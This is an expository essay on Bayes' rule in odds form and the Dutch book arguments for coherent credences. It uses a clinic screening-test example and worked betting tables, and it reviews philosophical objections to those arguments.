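# Why Prior Odds, Likelihood Ratio and Posterior Odds Must Fit Bayes' Rule, and Whether Coherence Is Required

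## Prior odds, likelihood ratios and posterior odds

Bayes' rule is an equation of probability theory that connects how probable a hypothesis was before some evidence came in, how strongly the evidence bears on it, and how probable it is given the evidence. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject was published posthumously in 1763. Doctors and statisticians use it to calculate probabilities, and philosophers in Bayesian epistemology also use it as a standard for opinions. These philosophers treat belief as a matter of degree. They measure degrees of belief, which they call credences, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and ask which combinations of credences a reasonable person may hold.

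Suppose someone states how likely a patient was to be sick before a test, how strongly a positive result favours sickness, and how likely the patient is to be sick given a positive result. Bayes' rule allows only some combinations of these three numbers, and philosophers call a person whose numbers violate the rule incoherent. Since the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, they have argued about why incoherence is a fault and whether it is irrational.

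### The screening example

Arbital's online tutorial *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* includes an example in which a clinic uses a test strip to screen patients for a disease. One patient in five has the disease. The strip turns black for 90% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it. If a patient's strip turns black, how probable is it that the patient has the disease?

Write H for the hypothesis that the patient is sick and E for the evidence that the strip turns black, with not-H and not-E for their negations. Among 100 typical patients the counts come out like this:

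| | Black strip (E) | No black strip (not-E) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick (H) | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy (not-H) | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| All | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Of the 42 strips that turn black, 18 belong to sick patients, so the probability that a patient with a black strip is sick is 18/42 = 3/7, or about 43%. The test detects nine in ten sick patients, but the probability is still below one half because healthy patients outnumber sick ones four to one and account for most of the black strips.

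Odds give the same answer faster. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. James Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), gives the example of a racehorse at 7-to-5, which has a 7/12 chance of winning; in general, odds of a:b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b). The prior odds, before the strip comes into it, are 20:80, or 1:4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false: 90% over 30%, or 3:1. In medical terms it is the true positive rate over the false positive rate. Multiply the two and the result is the posterior odds, the odds of H against not-H given E:

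$$(1:4) \times (3:1) = (3:4)$$

Odds of 3:4 are a probability of 3/7, as before.

The word "likelihood" is easy to misread. Statisticians use it for the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, here 90%, which can differ greatly from the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, here 43%. Joyce illustrates the difference with mortality figures. About 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans that old died that year.

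Only ratios affect the answer. If the strip turned black for 45% of the sick and 15% of the healthy, half as many strips would turn black, but three in seven of them would still come from sick patients. A strip that does not turn black is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10% to 70%, or 1:7. It lowers the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 1:28, which matches the 2 sick and 56 healthy patients in the table.

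### Where the rule comes from

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of E:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

The definition applies only where P(E) is above zero. Swapping the letters gives P(E | H) = P(H and E)/P(H), and therefore P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H). The same holds with not-H in place of H. Now divide the probability of H given E by the probability of not-H given E:

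$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)/P(E)}{P(\text{not-}H \text{ and } E)/P(E)} = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(\text{not-}H \text{ and } E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. P(E) cancels in the second step, so there is no need to know how often the strip turns black overall. With the clinic's numbers, the last two expressions are 0.18/0.24 and (0.20/0.80) × (0.90/0.30), and both equal 3/4.

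The proof holds even when the two hypotheses are not each other's negations. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, gives a murder mystery as an example. Miss Scarlet is at first twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the killer, but if Plum is the killer, there is a 60% chance that he used a lead pipe, compared with 6% for Scarlet. Once the weapon is found to be a lead pipe, multiplying the prior odds of 1:2 for Plum against Scarlet by the likelihood ratio of 10:1 makes Plum five times as likely as Scarlet, whatever probability the other suspects have.

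### A triplet that breaks the rule

One person's prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior odds for the same H and E form a triplet. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the product of the other two, so any two of the numbers determine the third. For example, if the prior odds are 1:4 and the posterior odds are 3:4, the likelihood ratio must be 3:1. If the likelihood ratio is 3:1 and the posterior odds are 3:4, the prior odds must be 1:4.

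Suppose a clinician states prior odds of 1:4, a likelihood ratio of 3:1, and posterior odds of 3:1, which is a credence of 0.75. The correct posterior odds are 3:4. The clinician might have written these odds as 0.75 and mistaken that for a probability, or might have given the likelihood ratio as the answer and forgotten the prior.

Each number in the triplet is possible on its own, but the three are inconsistent together. Prior odds of 1:4 and posterior odds of 3:1 would be consistent if the likelihood ratio were 12:1, as it would be for a strip that blackened for 90% of the sick and 7.5% of the healthy. A likelihood ratio of 3:1 and posterior odds of 3:1 would be consistent if half the patients were sick. The inconsistency is large. If three quarters of the 42 black strips came from sick patients, the clinic would need more than 31 sick patients, but it has only 20. Even a second black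 strip, from a test whose errors were independent of the first's, would raise the odds only to 9:4, a probability of about 69%.

### Credence as a fair price

A credence of 0.2 is harder to explain than a count of patients, because a credence is a state of mind.

Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained degrees of belief through betting. If a ticket pays $1 when the patient is sick and nothing otherwise, a person's fair price for it is the price at which they would be willing either to buy or to sell it. De Finetti defined the person's degree of belief as that price, as Alan Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. A clinician with a credence of 0.2 that the patient is sick prices the ticket at 20 cents. By the clinician's estimate, a buyer then has a 20% chance of gaining 80 cents and an 80% chance of losing 20 cents,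 so the expected gain is zero.

The definition is too literal. Some people refuse to bet, and some would buy only at a lower price than they would sell at. A bet can also change the credence it is meant to measure. Hájek points out that a large wager on "I will sleep well tonight" may cause insomnia. A common fix, from Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, is to define the credence as the price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

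A person's fair price for a conditional bet on H given E measures their conditional credence, which is their credence in H on the supposition that E. The ticket for this bet pays $1 if the strip turns black and the patient is sick, and nothing if the strip turns black and the patient is healthy. If the strip does not turn black, the bet is off and the buyer gets the price back. In the clinic the break-even price is 3/7 of a dollar, about 43 cents. If 100 buyers each buy a ticket, one for each patient, 58 get their money back, 18 gain 4/7 of a dollar each and 24 lose 3/7 each, so total gains equal total losses. The clinician with the faulty triplet prices the ticket at 75 cents.

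This way of measuring bears on a dispute about the equation that opened the derivation. Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, notes that philosophers disagree over whether it defines conditional credence or sets a norm for it. If it is a definition, a person's conditional credence is the ratio of two other credences, so nobody can violate the equation, and the clinician who says 0.75 has only misreported that ratio. If judging H on the supposition that E is a separate attitude with its own price, that price can differ from the ratio, and a person can violate the equation. The idea of an incoherent triplet makes best sense on the second view.

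### Coherence is not accuracy

A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, including the rule for conditional credences. The basic laws are that no credence is below 0, a logical truth gets credence 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of the credences in each. The term comes from de Finetti, who called credences "incoherent" if they expose their holder to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the holder's own prices but together lose money whatever happens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, a theorem shows that credences expose their holder to a Dutch book exactly when they break the laws of probability, and many writers now call any credences that break these laws incoherent.

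Coherent credences can be very inaccurate. Suppose a second clinician in the same clinic believes, without good grounds, that four in five patients are sick. With prior odds of 4:1 and a likelihood ratio of 3:1, this clinician arrives at posterior odds of 12:1, a credence of about 0.92. The calculation is correct, but the result is further from the clinic's 43% than the 0.75 of the incoherent colleague, who had the right prior and likelihood ratio.

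Hájek compares coherence in credences to consistency in ordinary beliefs. A consistent story can be entirely false, and a person could, without violating the laws of probability, be certain that some English sentence rules the universe. Arbital gives the more serious example of Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, who told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the absence of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". An absence of sabotage is more probable if there is no conspiracy than if there is one, so the likelihood ratio for a conspiracy should be below 1, and the absence should have lowered Warren's suspicion. But someone who thought conspirators would be quieter than innocent people could become more suspicious and stay coherent, because Bayes' rule alone does not correct a bad likelihood ratio.

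Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians want further rules. One such rule is that a person should spread credence evenly over possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them.

### Two meanings of "posterior"

In the screening example, the posterior of 3/7 is ambiguous. It may be a conditional credence that the clinician holds before anyone uses the strip, or the credence that the clinician adopts after seeing the strip turn black.

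Suppose that on Monday a clinician has a credence of 0.2 that the patient is sick, accepts the 90% and 30% likelihoods, and has a conditional credence of 3/7 that the patient is sick if the strip turns black. On Tuesday the strip turns black and the clinician settles on 0.75. Monday's credences are coherent. Tuesday's are too, because the laws of probability allow the clinician to be certain that the strip is black and 75% confident that the patient is sick. The triplet violates Bayes' rule only when it combines Monday's prior odds and likelihood ratio with Tuesday's posterior odds. But a clinician who prices the conditional bet at 75 cents on Monday is incoherent that same day, even if the strip is never used.

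Faulting the change from Monday to Tuesday requires a further principle, and the usual one is conditionalization. Under this principle, a person who learns E and nothing more should adopt as new credences the old credences conditional on E. In the table, this means striking out the 58 patients without a black strip and rescaling the other 42 so that their shares sum to 1, which leaves the ratio of sick to healthy among them at 18 to 24. If the clinician also learned on Tuesday that the patient's whole household had the disease, the clinician would have learned more than E, and 3/7 would no longer be the credence to adopt.

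William Talbott, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, held that the definition of conditional probability is "of little epistemological significance" until it is combined with a principle for updating probabilities. Not every Bayesian accepts such a principle as a general rule. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Richard Jeffrey quoted a formulation in which new probabilities always equal the old conditional ones, and replied that he was not a Bayesian in that sense. He used the name for the rule of choosing whatever maximizes expected utility.

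Nobody disputes the theorem, which Joyce calls a "mathematical triviality". The clinic's counts obey it because they are counts of the same hundred people. People's credences need not, and psychologists have often found them breaking the probability laws. So an argument has to show that credences ought to obey those laws, and an argument about credences held together on Monday does not automatically cover the step to Tuesday. The best-known argument for Monday's credences is the Dutch book. Suppose a clinician already holds the faulty triplet on Monday. A bookmaker who knows those three numbers and the clinician's fair price for a bet that the strip will turn black can put together bets that the clinician thinks fair but that together lose the clinician money, whether the patient is sick or healthy and whether or not the strip turns black.

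## Why three inconsistent numbers guarantee a loss

Suppose the clinician with the faulty triplet holds all these credences on Monday: 0.2 that the patient is sick, 0.9 that the strip will turn black if the patient is sick, 0.3 that it will turn black if the patient is healthy, and 0.75 that the patient is sick if the strip turns black. If the clinician also considers these numbers fair prices for bets, a bookmaker can combine four tickets into a Dutch book.

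The Dutch book depends on the product rule, P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H). If conditional credences have their own betting prices, the rule has to be argued for rather than taken as a definition, and attempts to do so go back to Bayes.

### The product rule as a rule about prices

Bayes's essay defined an event's probability through the fair value of a claim that pays money if the event happens. To find the probability that two events both happen, he compared the value of a claim on both now with its value once one of them has happened. In the clinic example, suppose a ticket pays $1 if the patient is sick and the strip turns black, and is worth x dollars now. If the patient proves to be sick, the ticket is worth 90 cents and its holder has gained 0.90 − x dollars. If the patient proves to be healthy, the ticket is worthless and its holder has lost x dollars. With odds of 1:4 on sickness,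 the expected gain equals the expected loss when 0.2 × (0.90 − x) = 0.8 × x, so x is 0.18, which is 0.2 × 0.9.

Hájek (2008), in the handbook chapter *Dutch Book Arguments*, notes that the philosopher of science John Earman found some anticipation of the Dutch book argument in Bayes. But Bayes's proof relies on an assumption about how opinions change over time, namely that the ticket's value after the sickness is discovered will equal its earlier value on the supposition of sickness.

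Ramsey did without it. In "Truth and Probability" he measured a person's degree of belief in one proposition given another by the odds at which the person would now bet on the first, with the bet valid only if the second is true. He warned that this need not be the degree of belief the person would have after coming to believe the second proposition, since the news might upset the person's other opinions too. His proof of the product rule chains two fair bets together. In the clinic it goes like this:

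- The clinician pays 18 cents for a ticket that pays 90 cents if the patient is sick.
- The clinician pays 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the strip turns black, with the money back if the patient is healthy.

If the patient is healthy, the clinician gets the 90 cents back and is down 18 cents. If the patient is sick, the 90-cent payout covers the cost of the strip ticket, so the clinician has again spent 18 cents and receives $1 if the strip turns black. The two purchases together are therefore equivalent to an 18-cent ticket on "sick and black", and all their prices are Monday prices. If the clinician would pay 25 cents for that combined ticket, a bookmaker can sell it to the clinician for 25 cents, buy the two parts from the clinician for a net 18 cents, and keep the other 7.

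Ramsey cared mainly about how to measure belief, and he mentioned only in passing that a person who obeys the laws of probability cannot have a book made against them. De Finetti put the sure loss at the centre. In a 1931 paper, which Eaton and Freedman, in *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors*, translate freely, he wrote that someone whose prices break the laws "sins against coherence" and is bound to lose money to any opponent who spots the error and bets accordingly. In *Foresight*, which first appeared in French in 1937, he applied the idea to conditional bets. Say a person prices a $1 ticket on "H and E" at j, a $1 ticket on E at e, and a $1 conditional ticket on H given E at q. There are three cases to consider (E with H, E without H, and no E) and three stakes for the opponent to choose. The person's result in each case is a linear function of the stakes, which makes three equations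 in three unknowns, and the determinant of the system is

$$j - q \times e$$

Unless the determinant is zero, the opponent can solve the equations for any three results, including a loss of $1,000 in every case. The only protection is the product rule, j = q × e. Fuchs and Schack (2018) point out in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* that this makes Bayes' rule a theorem connecting independently defined quantities, whereas textbooks usually define conditional probability by the ratio formula.

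### Four bets against the faulty triplet

The clinician has not stated prices for two of de Finetti's three tickets, the one on E and the one on "H and E", but the clinician's four numbers are enough for a book. The bookmaker arranges the following bets, all on Monday, each at the clinician's own price. A $100 ticket pays $100 if it wins.

| The clinician... | Sick, black | Sick, not black | Healthy, black | Healthy, not black |
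|---|---|---|---|---|
| buys $100 on sick given black, for $75 | +25.00 | 0 | −75.00 | 0 |
| buys $75 on black given healthy, for $22.50 | 0 | 0 | +52.50 | −22.50 |
| sells $25 on black given sick, for $22.50 | −2.50 | +22.50 | 0 | 0 |
| sells $45 on sick, for $9 | −36.00 | −36.00 | +9.00 | +9.00 |
| **Total** | **−13.50** | **−13.50** | **−13.50** | **−13.50** |

The result of the ticket on sickness given black depends on both the patient and the strip, and the stakes are chosen so that the two tickets on the strip remove the dependence on the strip. Whatever colour the strip is, the clinician now loses $22.50 if the patient is healthy and gains $22.50 if the patient is sick. The three conditional bets therefore amount to a single even-money bet on sickness. In effect, the clinician has paid $22.50 for a ticket that pays $45 if the patient is sick, or 50 cents on the dollar.

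But the clinician's prior probability of sickness is 20%, which makes the same ticket worth $9, and the bookmaker buys it back at that price. The clinician has lost $13.50 before anyone has looked at the patient or the strip.

The clinician's stated posterior and likelihood ratio imply the 50-cent price for sickness, because they fit together only if half the patients are sick. The clinician therefore has two prices for one thing, and the four bets amount to buying at the lower price and selling at the higher. The bookmaker can do this without medical knowledge or an opinion about how often strips turn black. The argument assumes that a clinician who finds each bet fair alone will also find the four fair together, which critics of betting arguments dispute.

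### How large the loss is

Write p for the credence in H, a for the probability of E given H, b for the probability of E given not-H, and q for the stated posterior. The first three numbers fix the credence in E, which is P(E) = pa + (1 − p)b, and the correct posterior q* = pa/P(E). Suppose that q is too high, and let the person buy a $1 ticket on H given E at price q. The other stakes follow the same plan as before:

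- buy a ticket of size q on E given not-H, at price b per dollar;
- sell a ticket of size 1 − q on E given H, at price a per dollar;
- sell a ticket of size S = (1 − q)a + qb on H, at price p per dollar.

If H is true and E occurs, the ticket on H given E gains 1 − q and the ticket on E given H costs (1 − q)(1 − a), which leaves (1 − q)a. If H is true and E does not occur, the person keeps the price of the sold ticket on E given H, which is also (1 − q)a. If H is false, similar arithmetic gives −qb with or without E. Selling the ticket on H adds pS − S in the cases where H is true and pS where it is false, and the total is then the same in all four cases:

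$$pS - qb = pa - q\,[\,pa + (1-p)b\,] = P(E) \times (q^* - q)$$

The sure loss per dollar staked on H given E is P(E) × (q − q*). If q is too low, the bookmaker reverses every bet, and the loss is P(E) × (q* − q). For the clinician, the loss is 0.42 × (0.75 − 0.4286) = 0.135, or $13.50 on a $100 ticket.

A clinician who instead ignores the strip and keeps a credence of 0.2 in sickness given a black strip loses $9.60 per $100. One who confuses the probability of a black strip given sickness with the probability of sickness given a black strip, and so gives 0.9 for both, loses $19.80.

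As long as P(E) is above zero, the loss disappears only when q equals q*. Setting the middle expression in the formula to zero and rearranging gives q(1 − p)b = (1 − q)pa, and, provided none of the terms is zero, that is

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

The right side is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The four-bet book guarantees a loss for every triplet except those that obey Bayes' rule.

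The dollar loss is a poor measure of how bad a triplet is, because it also depends on P(E). If the strip turned black for 9% of the sick and 3% of the healthy, the same prior, ratio and posterior would lead to a loss of only $1.35 on a $100 ticket. A bookmaker would have to multiply the stakes by ten to win $13.50.

### When the person states only the ratio

A triplet contains the likelihood ratio, 3:1, but not the 0.9 and 0.3 it comes from. The four-bet book needs both numbers because they are the prices of two of its tickets. A bookmaker who has only the triplet has to find bets that are fair whatever those prices are.

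One such bet is a swap. The clinician's ticket on "sick and black" is worth 0.2 × a, and the ticket on "healthy and black" is worth 0.8 × b. Since a is three times b, the values are 0.6b and 0.8b, which stand as 3 to 4 for every possible b. Four tickets on "sick and black" are therefore worth three on "healthy and black", and the clinician should be willing to give the four and take the three. (This uses the product rule for the joint tickets. A clinician who priced them differently would fall to the earlier book of Ramsey's kind.)

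The bookmaker makes the swap with $1 tickets and sells the clinician a $7 conditional ticket on sickness given black, for $5.25. The results are:

| | Black, sick | Black, healthy | Not black |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 ticket on sick given black | +1.75 | −5.25 | 0 |
| Swap | −4.00 | +3.00 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−2.25** | **−2.25** | **0** |

The clinician loses $2.25 if the strip turns black and breaks even otherwise. That loss is $0.32 per dollar on the conditional ticket, which equals q − q*.

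That is not yet a Dutch book, since the clinician loses nothing in one outcome. To complete it, the bookmaker also needs the clinician's price for a bet on a black strip, which can be any price above zero. Suppose it is 42 cents on the dollar. The bookmaker sells the clinician a ticket for 94.5 cents that pays $2.25 if the strip turns black. If it does, the payout cancels the $2.25 loss, so the clinician is down 94.5 cents whether or not the strip turns black. That is again 0.135 per dollar on the conditional ticket, so the two books take the same amount when the prices agree. Fuchs and Schack use a side bet of this kind in an argument about credences held at different times. Theirs is half as large, so the person loses either way, but loses more if the condition holds.

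### Evidence the person gives no chance

The side bet is useless if the person's price for E is zero. Suppose the clinician gives a green strip a credence of 0 but still has a conditional price for sickness given a green strip. If the prior is strictly between 0 and 1, a and b must both be zero, so the likelihood ratio and q* are both 0/0, which is undefined. In the formula for the book, pa and P(E) are both zero, so the person's result is zero whatever q is.

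So the sure-loss argument puts no limit on q here. Even paying $17 for a $1 ticket does not guarantee the clinician a loss. The clinician would lose at least $16 if the strip turned green, but would get the $17 back if it did not. The bookmaker cannot add a loss in the second case, because the clinician will pay nothing for a side ticket on green.

Zero probabilities like those of the green strips are routine in statistics. If a blood test reports a concentration on a continuous scale, the usual models give every exact reading a probability of zero, even though one of those readings will occur. Statisticians then use a ratio of probability densities as the likelihood ratio. The four-bet book covers any interval of readings with a positive probability, however narrow, so the posteriors for intervals must obey Bayes' rule. Without a further requirement, the posterior for an exact reading need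 not be the limit of the posteriors for narrower and narrower intervals around it.

There are two common ways to strengthen coherence. One is to ignore the cases in which every bet is off and forbid any set of bets that loses in all the remaining cases. This rules out the $17 price, because the ticket loses whenever the bet is on. The conditional credences given a green strip must then obey the laws of probability, so each lies between 0 and 1, and the credences in sickness and health add up to 1. Any q from 0 to 1 is still allowed, but the value the clinician chooses serves as a prior for further evidence. If the clinician also has opinions about what a fever would show given a green strip, those must fit q by Bayes' rule. The matching mathematics treats conditional probability as basic, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* trace to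 Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi.

The other is strict coherence, which forbids any set of bets that might lose and cannot win. Someone with a credence of 0 in something possible violates it, because they would give away a ticket that pays out if that thing happens. Strict coherence therefore requires positive credence in everything that could happen, which removes the zero case. It also rules out the ratio-only triplet even without the side bet, since the triplet's bets can lose and cannot win. However, at most countably many mutually exclusive outcomes can have positive probability, so nobody can be strictly coherent about every exact reading on a continuous scale.

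The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michael Rescorla (2019) proved a Dutch book theorem and its converse for a generalized rule for updating on such evidence.

### Why coherent prices are safe

So far the argument has a hole in it. If everybody were open to a Dutch book, incoherent or not, then the clinician's exposure would be no reason to change the triplet. Hájek makes the point with mortality: people who violate a given rule will die, but so will those who obey it. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman closed the hole independently in 1955 by proving the converse theorem, that no set of bets at coherent prices loses in every case. (Lehman's paper is also the earliest use of the term "Dutch book" that Eaton and Freedman could find.)

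If a person's prices come from a probability distribution, each bet at those prices has an expected value of zero under that distribution, and so does any finite sum of them. The bets therefore cannot lose money in every outcome, because results that are all negative cannot average to zero. Ichikawa (2021), in *Bayesianism, Conditional Probability and Laplace Law of Succession in Quantum Mechanics*, notes that the same holds for conditional bets, because the product rule makes their expected value zero too.

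If the clinician in the four-bet table corrects the posterior to 3/7 and keeps the same four stakes, the $100 ticket on sickness given black costs $42.86 instead of $75. This adds $32.14 to the two columns where the strip is black. The clinician now gains $18.64 if the strip turns black and loses $13.50 if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.42 and 0.58, the gain and the loss cancel. The clinician can still lose money, but a loss is no longer guaranteed.

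Both halves of the result follow from the separating-hyperplane theorem of linear algebra, which Nau uses as the main tool for studying coherence in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*. Each bet can be written as a list of four numbers, the person's gain or loss in each of the four cases. Combining bets in all possible sizes produces a flat surface through the origin of a four-dimensional space. Either that surface contains a list of four negative numbers, which is a Dutch book, or there are four weights, none negative and adding up to 1, under which every bet averages zero. Those weights are a probability distribution that yields the person's prices.

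In the clinic, the prices 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 allow only one set of weights: 0.18, 0.02, 0.24 and 0.56, the shares in the table of 100 patients. The price of sickness given black must therefore be 3/7.

The theorem covers only finite sets of bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that its truth depends on what counts as a sure loss. For example, a person may obey the basic axioms while having a credence of only 0.9 in a necessary truth that no rule of logic reveals, such as that nothing is both red and green all over. That person would lose for certain by betting against it. The theorem also doesn't rule out losses from bad opinions. The coherent colleague who thinks four in five patients are sick would pay about 92 cents for a conditional ticket that wins for 3 of every 7 patients with black strips, and so would lose an average of 49 cents per black strip to any bookmaker who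 knows the clinic's records.

### A bookmaker who posts odds after the data

All these books depend on the person's own price for the strip given sickness. In statistics, the likelihoods usually come from a model that everyone accepts. David Freedman and Roger Purves asked in "Bayes' Method for Bookies" (1969) what happens when the bookmaker chooses only the posterior odds. Their setup reverses the roles, so the bookmaker posts the odds and a gambler tries to profit from them.

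Eaton and Freedman describe the set-up as a game with a master of ceremonies, who picks the true state of affairs and draws data from the model for that state. Everyone sees the data. The bookmaker posts odds, and the gambler, who does not know the true state, bets amounts that may depend on the data.

Let the state be sick or healthy and the data be the colour of the strip, with the clinic's 90% and 30%. Suppose that the bookmaker posts a probability of sickness of 3/4 after a black strip, and 1/29 after a strip that does not turn black. The gambler decides in advance to do the following:

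- if the strip turns black, bet against sickness, risking $25 to win $75;
- if it does not, bet $12.86 on sickness at 28 to 1, to win $360.

If the patient is sick, the gambler loses $25 with probability 0.9 and wins $360 with probability 0.1, an average gain of $13.50. If the patient is healthy, the gambler wins $75 with probability 0.3 and loses $12.86 with probability 0.7, again an average gain of $13.50. The gambler can lose on any one patient but comes out ahead over many patients, whatever the mix of sick and healthy.

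The figure of $13.50 arises because the bookmaker has again priced sickness at 20 cents in one place and 50 in another. Posted odds of 1:28 after a strip that stays pale correspond to a prior of 1:4, and posted odds of 3:1 after a black strip correspond to a prior of 1:1. The gambler's bet after a pale strip has the same average results, +$36 for a sick patient and −$9 for a healthy one, as buying the $45 ticket on sickness for $9 in the four-bet book.

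Freedman and Purves proved the general result for finite sets of states and possible data. If no prior distribution would produce the posted odds by Bayes' rule, the gambler has a plan with a positive expected gain in every state. If some prior would produce them, no such plan exists, because the gambler's expected gains average to zero over that prior. This gambler wins only on average, whereas de Finetti's opponent wins for certain. Eaton and Freedman remark that some readers see the result as a small variation on de Finetti, while others see it as a major and even subversive idea.

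The result is also weaker than the four-bet book because it does not use the bookmaker's stated prior. A bookmaker who posts 3/4 after a black strip and 1/8 after a pale one is safe, since a prior of one half fits both. If the same bookmaker had also offered odds of 1:4 on sickness before the test, the gambler could bet on sickness at those odds and against it after a black strip, and would again gain $13.50 on average. The posted odds after a black strip can never show on their own that a bookmaker is incoherent, because some prior always fits a single posterior strictly between 0 and 1. Checking for incoherence therefore requires the odds for every result the strip might show.

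Applying Bayes' formula does not protect a statistician from losing bets if the "prior" is not a probability distribution. Eaton and Freedman study a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended for the unknown variances and covariances of several normally distributed quantities. Its total mass is infinite instead of 1, and many Bayesians use it because it seems to favour no answer. In the smallest case their formulas cover, a statistician sees two pairs of measurements, drawn from a distribution with mean zero, and must predict a third pair. A gambler can bet that the square of the third pair's first measurement will be smaller than the sum of the squares of the first measurements in the two earlier pairs. This happens with probability 1/√2, about 71%, whatever the true variances and covariance. A statistician who applies Bayes' formula to Jeffreys's prior gives it a probability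 of only 50% and so sells a $1 bet on it for 50 cents. A gambler who buys at that price gains about 21 cents per bet on average.

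## What a guaranteed loss shows about belief

The clinician with the faulty triplet would lose $13.50 for certain in the four-bet book, but only by placing the bets, and most people with inconsistent numbers never place any. Getting from the theorem to a fault in the clinician's beliefs takes four further premises:

- A person's credences fix the prices at which that person should regard bets as fair.
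- Bets that are fair one at a time are fair when held together.
- A set of prices that allows a sure loss is defective.
- The defect lies in the credences behind the prices.

Philosophers have attacked all four. Many defenders of the argument have responded by keeping the theorem and dropping the bookmaker.

### Do credences fix prices?

The price someone should pay for a conditional bet can differ from their conditional credence, as Hájek illustrates with a case adapted from Colin Howson. A man thinks that if the CIA is spying on him, he will probably never know it. His conditional credence in "I know that the CIA is spying on me", given that it is, is therefore low. Yet he should pay a high price for the matching conditional bet, because once he finds out that the condition holds, he knows that he is being spied on, and he wins. The price and the credence differ because finding out about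 the condition changes whether the proposition he bet on is true. Seeing a strip turn black doesn't change whether the patient is sick, so in the clinic the conditional price is still a reasonable measure of conditional credence.

The premise also assumes that a person has one exact price for each bet. Howson (1993) defends the argument in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* but calls this assumption "almost certainly false outside rather narrow betting situations". Hájek points out that someone who would pay nothing for any ticket that pays $1 if it wins, and would sell none for less than $1, is safe from every Dutch book.

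A narrower gap gives less protection. Suppose the clinician sets a margin on each of the four tickets, buying only at that many cents per dollar below the stated credence and selling only at that many above it. With a margin of 9 cents, the bookmaker can still construct a sure loss, though with different stakes. With a margin of 10 cents, the bookmaker cannot, because a prior of 0.30, likelihoods of 1 and 0.20 and a posterior of 0.68 fit Bayes' rule and all fall inside the margins. The clinician's error is large enough for the bookmaker to exploit even when the credences are quite vague, but a small error would not be.

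Brian Hedden raised a different objection in 2013, which Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, sets out and answers. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't. If credences fix prices, a £100 ticket on rain is worth £60 to this person, who should gladly sell one for £65. But now weight each outcome of the sale by the person's credence in it:

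$$0.6 \times (-35) + 0.2 \times 65 = -8$$

By that calculation the person should refuse. Hedden thinks the second calculation is the right guide to action, even for incoherent people, and someone who follows it would refuse some of the bets that a Dutch book needs.

Pettigrew replies that the second calculation also goes wrong. Suppose two people both have a credence of 0 that it won't rain, but one has a credence of 0.01 that it will and the other has 0.99. If they weight outcomes by credence, both should pay anything up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, which seems absurd for the first person. Pettigrew concludes that an incoherent person may follow either rule, and that credences are irrational if they even permit a sure loss.

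The clinician's numbers likewise give two different expected gains for the $75 conditional ticket. The posterior gives 0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75 = 0. The credences that the prior and likelihoods imply for "sick and black" and "healthy and black" give 0.18 × 25 − 0.24 × 75 = −$13.50. A clinician who trusts the second figure turns the ticket down, so the four-bet book never begins. According to Pettigrew, Hedden holds that when a person's credences make the expected-value rule give incompatible verdicts, the credences are at fault. On that view, the clinician is still irrational despite avoiding the loss.

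### Are fair bets fair together?

The second premise is often called the package principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. This person might accept either of two $2 bets for the chance to win enough for a newspaper, but would refuse both together, since losing both would mean walking home. Placing one bet can also change the value of another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, while knowing that she hates him betting on politics. Placing the first bet lowers the value of the second.

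De Finetti dealt with the changing value of money by keeping the stakes small. This works if the value changes smoothly. Halving every stake in the four-bet book halves the sure loss but cuts the distortion to roughly a quarter, so at small enough stakes the loss outweighs the distortion. It doesn't work at a threshold, such as having just enough for a bus fare. Ramsey had also noticed earlier that people may ignore small stakes out of a "reluctance to bother with trifles".

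The other standard answer is to set the stakes in utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person, instead of in dollars. Hájek thinks this threatens the Dutch book argument, because the usual way of defining utility depends on a theorem that also goes back to Ramsey. The theorem says that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility with coherent credences. Anyone who accepts those conditions already has an argument for coherence, so the Dutch book argument adds little.

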